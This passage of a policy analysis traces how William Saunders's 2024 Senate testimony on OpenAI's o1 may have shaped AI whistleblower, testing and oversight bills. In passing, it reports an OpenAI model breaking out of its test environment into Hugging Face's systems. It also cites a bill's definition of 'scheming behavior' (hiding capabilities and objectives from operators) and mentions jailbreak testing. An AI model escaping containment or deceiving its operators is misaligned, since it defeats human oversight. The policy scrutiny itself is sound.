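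Blackburn, Hawley and Klobuchar all questioned witnesses at the September 2024 hearing, so they had the chance to hear or read what Saunders wanted. None of them asked about whistleblower protection. Blumenthal did, but he was not listed as a sponsor of the bill. Grassley, who led the bill, does not speak in the transcript.

The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would forbid employers to retaliate against current or former employees and independent contractors who report either of two things:

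- **An AI violation:** a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.
- **An AI security vulnerability:** a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art.

Under the bill, the person reporting must reasonably believe that the conduct falls under one of these definitions, but does not have to be right. Luskin stresses in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law.

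#### Danger that breaks no law

The second half of the definition of a violation most clearly matches Saunders's testimony. He asked for protection that did not depend on a breach of law, and the bill would provide it.

The bill would not go as far as Saunders did. He spoke of any suspected harm or risk imposed on society, while the bill would require the danger to be substantial and specific and the report to concern someone's failure to respond to it.

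The o1 finding shows how much that second condition could matter. OpenAI had tested the model for biological risk and published the result, so an employee who told Congress only that o1 could help experts plan would not clearly have been reporting a failure to respond. The employee would have had a stronger case arguing that OpenAI released the model before testing whether it could help novices in a laboratory. A court would then have to decide whether the employee could reasonably consider that an inadequate response to a specific danger.

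The "substantial and specific danger" wording in Grassley's bill also has an older source. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act already uses this standard, but covers only government employees. Federal law has protected disclosures of such dangers for decades, and courts have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking up. Grassley's bill would extend the standard to people who work on AI. Saunders never used the phrase, and the drafters could have found it without his testimony.

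Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap in current protections with the incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw the danger and warned a government body. Protections for private-sector staff generally apply only to reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only reports of legal violations.

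#### Security flaws

The bill also separately protects reports about security, which closely fits Saunders's testimony that flaws at OpenAI would have let him and hundreds of colleagues steal its most advanced models. An employee who reported such flaws to Congress under this bill would not need to show that the flaws broke any law.

Special protection for people who report security lapses fits a problem Saunders described, but he did not ask for it. The danger of theft was also well known before he spoke. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework had already required stronger security against theft for any model rated High.

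#### A government contact point

The bill does not include the contact point Saunders requested. It would protect reports to regulators, the Attorney General, law enforcement agencies, members of Congress and congressional committees, as well as to supervisors and certain colleagues. But it would not create an office to receive concerns about AI or assign an existing office to do so. An employee worried about biological risk would still have to work out which official understood the subject.

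The bill gives the Department of Labor a role only after an employer has retaliated. The whistleblower could then complain to the department, and could generally sue the employer in federal court if the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days. A whistleblower who won would be entitled to reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. This partly addresses Mitchell's worry about employees who lose their jobs and then cannot pay a lawyer, although the money would come only after they had won.

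#### Agreements that silence former staff

No contract could take away the rights the bill grants. A former OpenAI employee who had signed a non-disparagement agreement would still be protected when reporting a qualifying danger to Congress. A company also could not require the employee to use arbitration, a private process for settling disputes, before seeking relief.

The bill would neither ban non-disparagement agreements nor protect statements to journalists or the public, so a company could apparently still ask departing staff to stay silent in public. The bill's protections fall well short of what the Right to Warn letter asked of companies.

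The bill forbids retaliation in the terms of "employment or post-employment", so it would probably cover a company that cancelled someone's equity because that person had spoken to Congress. But Saunders described a threat to take equity from anyone who refused to sign, whether or not they had reported anything. Because the bill bars punishment for a report, it might not protect someone who had not yet made one.

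### What the sponsors cite

The bill does not meet the first grade of evidence. It has no findings section, and its text does not mention Saunders, the hearing, OpenAI or o1.

Senator Grassley's own explanations suggest a different origin for the bill. His office's release introducing it gave one item of background, a 2024 letter to Sam Altman raising concerns about OpenAI's "alleged use of illegally restrictive NDAs" (nondisclosure agreements) and its employment, severance and non-disparagement agreements. A June 2025 release includes the same background note.

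That release, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, reported that 22 groups had written to Bill Cassidy, the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill, to support it. The reason it gave for the bill was that restrictive agreements discourage current and former employees from making disclosures to the federal government. Senator Grassley's office gave almost the same reason when it publicised an interview with him about the bill.

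These statements address the subject Saunders raised when Blumenthal asked about whistleblowers. But Grassley was already concerned about OpenAI's agreements when he wrote to Altman in the summer of 2024, before Saunders testified.

Supporters of the bill also made a broader argument. A release by Senator Coons's office (2025) quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying that employees have "firsthand knowledge" of practices that may endanger public safety. This would fit Saunders, but it could also be said of anyone else who signed the Right to Warn letter, and of many who did not.

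On this evidence, the bill belongs in the third grade. It matches Saunders's request for protection beyond breaches of law, but neither its full text nor the background and reasons in Grassley's releases cite him. This finding does not cover every statement by the seven sponsors. If one of them cited Saunders, in a floor speech for example, the bill would move up to the second grade.

### Earlier sources of the same ideas

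The Right to Warn letter is the most obvious alternative source for the match. Saunders and the other signatories complained in June, more than three months before the hearing, that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", and he made the same argument to the senators. If a drafter took the idea from him, it would be hard to tell whether it came from the letter or his testimony.

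Two years later, Sayidali and colleagues opened their case for federal whistleblower protection with Kokotajlo's refusal and the complaint in the letter about broad confidentiality agreements.

Saunders went further than the letter, which asked AI companies to voluntarily adopt four principles, including an anonymous reporting channel. He asked Congress for a law and wanted a contact point in the government. The bill's sponsors did not include the contact point, which was the more distinctive of his two requests. Its inclusion would have been better evidence of his influence than the bill's protection for reports of danger, which had several possible sources.

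A complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements also preceded the hearing. According to Sayidali and colleagues, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis, and the SEC made rules under it that targeted the tactics companies used to buy silence. The complaint therefore suggests an argument that OpenAI's agreements might break existing rules. Grassley's phrase "illegally restrictive" is closer to this argument than to the testimony, in which Saunders called the non-disparagement agreement restrictive but did not say it was illegal.

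Of these possible sources, Grassley's letter to Altman has the best-documented connection to the bill, because his office cites it. The hearing may have helped to persuade a co-sponsor, or given the senators' staff an example to use in private. Either is plausible for Hawley, who thanked the witnesses for being willing to speak up and later co-sponsored the bill. His thanks do not show which of their arguments, if any, led him to support it.

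### Attempts to pass the bill

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill that Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also said the amendment extended protection to contractors, but Grassley's 2025 bill already covered independent contractors.

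In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects. The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Saunders's testimony had therefore not led to federal protection for AI whistleblowers by that date, even if a sponsor had cited him.

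### California's SB 53

California has gone further than Congress by enacting SB 53, a law on the most capable, or "frontier", AI models. Its whistleblower provisions partly match what Saunders wanted because they protect some disclosures about safety risks. But according to Sayidali and colleagues, they cover only "catastrophic" risks, those that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

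California's test is much narrower than the one in Grassley's federal bill. A fault in an AI system that endangered 20 people would fall below California's threshold unless it also threatened enormous financial damage, but it might well count as a substantial and specific danger under Grassley's bill. Saunders's wording would also include it, since it covered any suspected harm or risk imposed on society.

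An employee worried about o1's biological abilities might also have struggled to meet the California test. A biological attack could easily kill more than 50 people, but the employee would have needed grounds for connecting o1 with harm on that scale. OpenAI had found that the model helped experts with planning and had described the resulting risk as limited.

The partial match puts SB 53 no higher than the third grade, and the case for influence is weaker than for the federal bill. None of the senators who heard Saunders sat in the California legislature, and the state was already debating AI safety over an earlier bill, SB 1047, before he testified. The grade is provisional because it rests on what the law protects. If legislative staff cited Saunders, they most likely did so in their committee analyses of the bill, and a citation there would change the assessment.

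SB 53 may not keep its present form. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports on a House package that grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Trahan's office said the legislation would federalise frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The draft has its own whistleblower protections, according to Sayidali and colleagues, so the wording of those protections would matter even more to employees in California if Congress replaced the state laws. In September 2026, Obernolte said the separate parts of the package could be combined into one bill in time for a House vote in December.

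## Tracing the testimony into testing and oversight bills

Saunders also asked the senators for rules on how companies test AI systems and who checks the results. These requests were more relevant to o1 than his request for whistleblower protection, because OpenAI itself had tested the model, rated its risk and approved its release. Two later federal bills would have given the government a role in that process. Neither cites him, and his main ideas were already under discussion when he testified.

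### What Saunders wanted

In his prepared statement, Saunders wrote that regulation must prioritise "requirements for third-party testing, both before and after deployment". He added that the results "must be shared", but did not say whether he meant with the government, other companies or the public. He thought an independent oversight organisation and mandatory transparency would be important steps towards these goals.

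Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked whether regulation would hold back innovation. Saunders favoured adding requirements only once tests showed that a system had reached a dangerous capability. According to Hendrix's transcript, he wanted companies to know those requirements in advance. Otherwise, a company might have to choose between a system in which it had invested perhaps billions of dollars and unresolved safety concerns. He thought clear rules would also help the industry, since a large AI disaster could destroy trust in it, as he said Chernobyl had done to nuclear power.

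For o1, compulsory outside testing might have made the most difference. OpenAI had used outside testers, but no law required an outside check of its claim that the models did not enable non-experts to create a biological threat. A rule triggered by dangerous capabilities might have changed nothing. If lawmakers had copied OpenAI's risk scale and set the trigger at High, the rule would not have applied to o1, which was rated Medium.

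### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Saunders described two of his requests, the oversight body and the transparency rules, as part of "Senator Blumenthal and Senator Hawley's proposed framework", so he was endorsing a plan its sponsors had written without him.

The senators published the framework in September 2023, a year before Saunders testified. On 12 September that year, the subcommittee held a hearing that the Senate Judiciary Committee printed as *Legislating on Artificial Intelligence*. Under the framework, companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models would need a licence from an independent oversight body. To keep the licence, a company would have to test its models before deployment, and the body could audit applicants.

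Saunders went further than the framework by asking for third-party testing, more tests after deployment, and requirements that depended on the results. Each of these ideas also had an earlier source. Toner, who spoke just before him, called for "a rigorous third party audit ecosystem". OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release. Voluntary schemes such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already tied requirements to capabilities. A bill could therefore have included everything he asked for without its drafters drawing on his testimony.

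Saunders's support may still have been useful to the senators. Blumenthal asked the witnesses how he and Hawley could strengthen the framework. He later thanked Senator Durbin and others for their support, and said it encouraged the two sponsors to go forward. But Harris also supported the framework, saying that it already had many of the answers and that he would have recommended licensing and liability even if he had never read it. The senators had also held five earlier hearings on AI, so there is no good way to separate Saunders's contribution to their interest in a bill from everyone else's.

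Blumenthal also told Durbin that he would not hold him to supporting the bill itself, because the text was important, and that he hoped to have the text available "very, very shortly". The senators do not appear to have introduced a bill covering the whole framework in the three and a half months before that Congress ended. When they announced a narrower bill a year later, Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) said they had backed a "bipartisan legislative framework" in the previous Congress, but mentioned no bill based on it.

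### California's SB 1047

On the day of the hearing, California's SB 1047 was further along than any similar bill in Congress. The state legislature had passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom had yet to decide whether to sign it. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and hire outside auditors. Saunders's testimony came too late to affect the text but could still have affected Newsom's decision.

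OpenAI's biological rating was already part of that debate when Saunders testified. The day before, Firstpost reported Yoshua Bengio's argument that the Medium rating made legislation such as SB 1047 more urgent.

The difference in wording between Bengio and Saunders also gives a rough way to trace later references. If a bill or speech described o1 as a medium risk, the description probably came from the system card or press coverage of it, while Saunders's phrase about "the first system to show steps" probably came from the testimony.

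Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, and his veto message mentions neither Saunders nor o1. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The o1 results offered some support for this objection, because OpenAI had given the smaller o1-mini the same Medium rating as o1-preview. Saunders's proposal would have avoided part of the problem, since its requirements depended on a model's capabilities rather than the computing power that went into it. Both later federal bills still defined the models they covered by computing power.

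### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

Mitt Romney, a Republican from Utah, introduced this bill (S. 5616) on 19 December 2024, three months after Saunders's hearing. His co-sponsors were Republican Jerry Moran, Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and independent Angus King. None of the five speaks in the hearing's transcript.

Under the four-grade standard for the whistleblower bills, a citation in the bill itself would be the strongest evidence of influence. One finding in the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) cites a hearing from September 2023, a year before Saunders testified. A subcommittee of the Senate homeland security committee held that hearing, titled "Advanced Technology: Examining Threats to National Security". According to the finding, witnesses there testified that advanced AI models could assist in the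 development of extreme national security risks, and that the government might lack the authority to respond.

Saunders's testimony would have fitted easily into the same paragraph, but the bill cites a hearing held a year before his. Its other findings refer to the Defense Department, the State Department, the intelligence agencies and a national commission on AI. The bill does not name Saunders, his hearing, OpenAI or o1. This omission is stronger evidence against a connection than it would be in a bill without findings.

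The sponsors did not cite him when they explained the bill either. Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan “Preserving American Dominance in AI Act”* (2024) and Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* both trace it to a framework the group released in April 2024, five months before Saunders testified. King's office also compared the planned reviews to those of CFIUS, the government committee that examines foreign investments for threats to national security.

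His office described the biological danger as a future one. It said experts believed that advanced AI "could one day" help people develop biological and other weapons, and that the bill was limited to models "still yet to be developed". But in September Saunders had told the Senate about a model that could already help experts with planning. A sponsor who had relied on his testimony would have had an obvious reason to cite that model as a current example. The group may not have known about the o1 finding, or may have thought that help for experts was too limited to mention.

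The bill would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary. It covered models that were trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and were either general-purpose or designed for subjects such as biology. The office would write a test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Developers would run this "take-home test", as the sponsors called it, themselves before deployment and send in their results. Under the bill, they could finish a model before testing it, although FedScoop reported that the test would come before "development".

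After receiving the results, the office could spend up to 90 days reviewing the model, and could prohibit its deployment if the developer had not reduced the risks enough. A person who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The bill only partly matched what Saunders wanted. It would have let government officials review a developer's test results, but it did not require that review or third-party testing of the model. The closest match is the power to stop a release, because it depended on the risk a model posed. Computing power determined only which models developers had to test.

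The bill would also have required a comparison that OpenAI had not published for o1. The office would have had to establish a "baseline risk", meaning how able a person was to create a threat without a covered model, and then test for an increase above it. The bill did not specify whether this person was an expert or a beginner, although that is the main difference between Medium and High on OpenAI's scale. The kind of help Saunders described might have counted as an increase in risk if the baseline was an expert, but a beginner baseline would have required evidence about beginners that OpenAI lacked.

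The evidence that the testimony influenced the bill rates no higher than an uncited match, the third of the four grades. Even that match is weak, because the sponsors had their own earlier framework and cited a different hearing. They introduced the bill just over two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed with the Congress. *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, an entry in the AGORA archive of AI laws and policies, lists the bill as defunct.

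### The AI Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley introduced the second bill (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025, with Blumenthal as the original co-sponsor. Both men had led the hearing where Saunders testified, so this bill is the best place to look for his influence.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* opens with general statements about the opportunities and risks of AI and the need for a testing programme. It has no findings section, names no hearing, witness, company or model, and does not mention biological weapons. Its closest reference to them is in the definition of an "adverse AI incident", which includes a risk of "weaponization" by a foreign adversary or a terrorist organisation.

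The sponsors' own statements are no more specific, and neither senator named a witness in them. In Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Blumenthal said that AI companies had "rushed to market" with unsafe products that often lacked "basic due diligence and testing". He had already complained in his opening remarks at the hearing, before any witness spoke, that companies were "rushing to put sophisticated AI products into the market", so his 2025 statement may not derive from Saunders's similar charge that OpenAI had put deployment before rigor. If he took "due diligence" from the hearing, the likelier source is Mitchell, who used the term in her opening statement.

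Both federal bills include some of what Saunders asked for, but in different forms:

| Saunders's request | 2024 bill | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party testing before deployment | Developers run a test written by the government | The Energy Department offers tests and arranges outside assessments "to the extent feasible" |
| Third-party testing after deployment | No requirement | No specific requirement |
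| Shared results | Developers report to the Commerce Department, which gives Congress statistics on its reviews | Developers receive a report, and Congress receives a summary and analysis |
| Independent oversight body | A new office in the Commerce Department | A programme in the Energy Department, which may propose a new agency |
| Requirements triggered by dangerous capabilities | The government can block a model if its risks remain too high | No automatic requirement follows from a bad result |

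Under the 2025 bill in the last row, a developer would have to take part in a testing programme to deploy a model, but could release the model even if it did badly in the tests. The developer would have to hand over whatever the Energy Department requested, which could include the model's code, training data and weights (the numerical values it learns in training). A developer that refused could not deploy the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the bill would prohibit a model's deployment until it met "required safety criteria", but the bill contains no such criteria.

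The bill would therefore supply the information on which Saunders wanted to base requirements, but its sponsors left the requirements themselves for later. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing. The plan could also propose a new agency. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

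Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had made licensing and an independent overseer central to their 2023 framework. Saunders endorsed the overseer in front of them, and it was the only structural reform he explicitly linked to their framework. A year after his testimony, the senators moved away from both proposals, introducing a bill that included them only as possible recommendations. They may have thought that a testing programme had a better chance of passing.

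Two details in the bill are closer to his testimony. The department's tests must "match or exceed" the jailbreaking techniques it expects people to use in practice. Saunders had explained jailbreaking to the senators and told them that every AI system was vulnerable to it. The bill also defines "scheming behavior" to cover an AI system that deceives its operators by hiding its true capabilities and objectives. Saunders had warned of systems that might "hide misbehavior until deployed".

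These matches are stronger evidence than a general call for testing because they are more specific, but they do not point to Saunders alone. Jailbreaking was a well-known problem, and OpenAI had published test results on it in the o1 system card. Blumenthal, the chairman, had also warned in his opening remarks that AI as smart as people could deceive them, manipulate them and conceal facts. If the definition of scheming originated in the hearing, it could have come from him.

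The bill also matches the testimony without citing it, but influence is more plausible here than with Romney's because both sponsors heard the testimony. A speech or letter in which either sponsor cited Saunders as a reason for the bill would raise it to the second grade. So far, the bill's documented source is the senators' own framework, which Axios's report on the bill mentioned without referring to the hearing.

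The bill has made little recorded progress. LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, gives its latest action as referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, with text collected in February 2026, lists it as proposed but not enacted. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders in mid-September 2026 for a vote on "their AI bill". That phrase could refer to the Risk Evaluation Act or to a bill on personal data and AI that the two senators introduced in July 2025.

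By the end of that month, Hawley was also promoting a separate plan to make companies liable when they recklessly design AI agents that cause harm. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that at a hearing on 30 September he gave the examples of an agent that crashes a hospital emergency room and one that shuts down a bank. He said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence and that he wanted to talk about holding companies responsible for their products. In MeriTalk's account, he mentions neither Saunders nor biological weapons.
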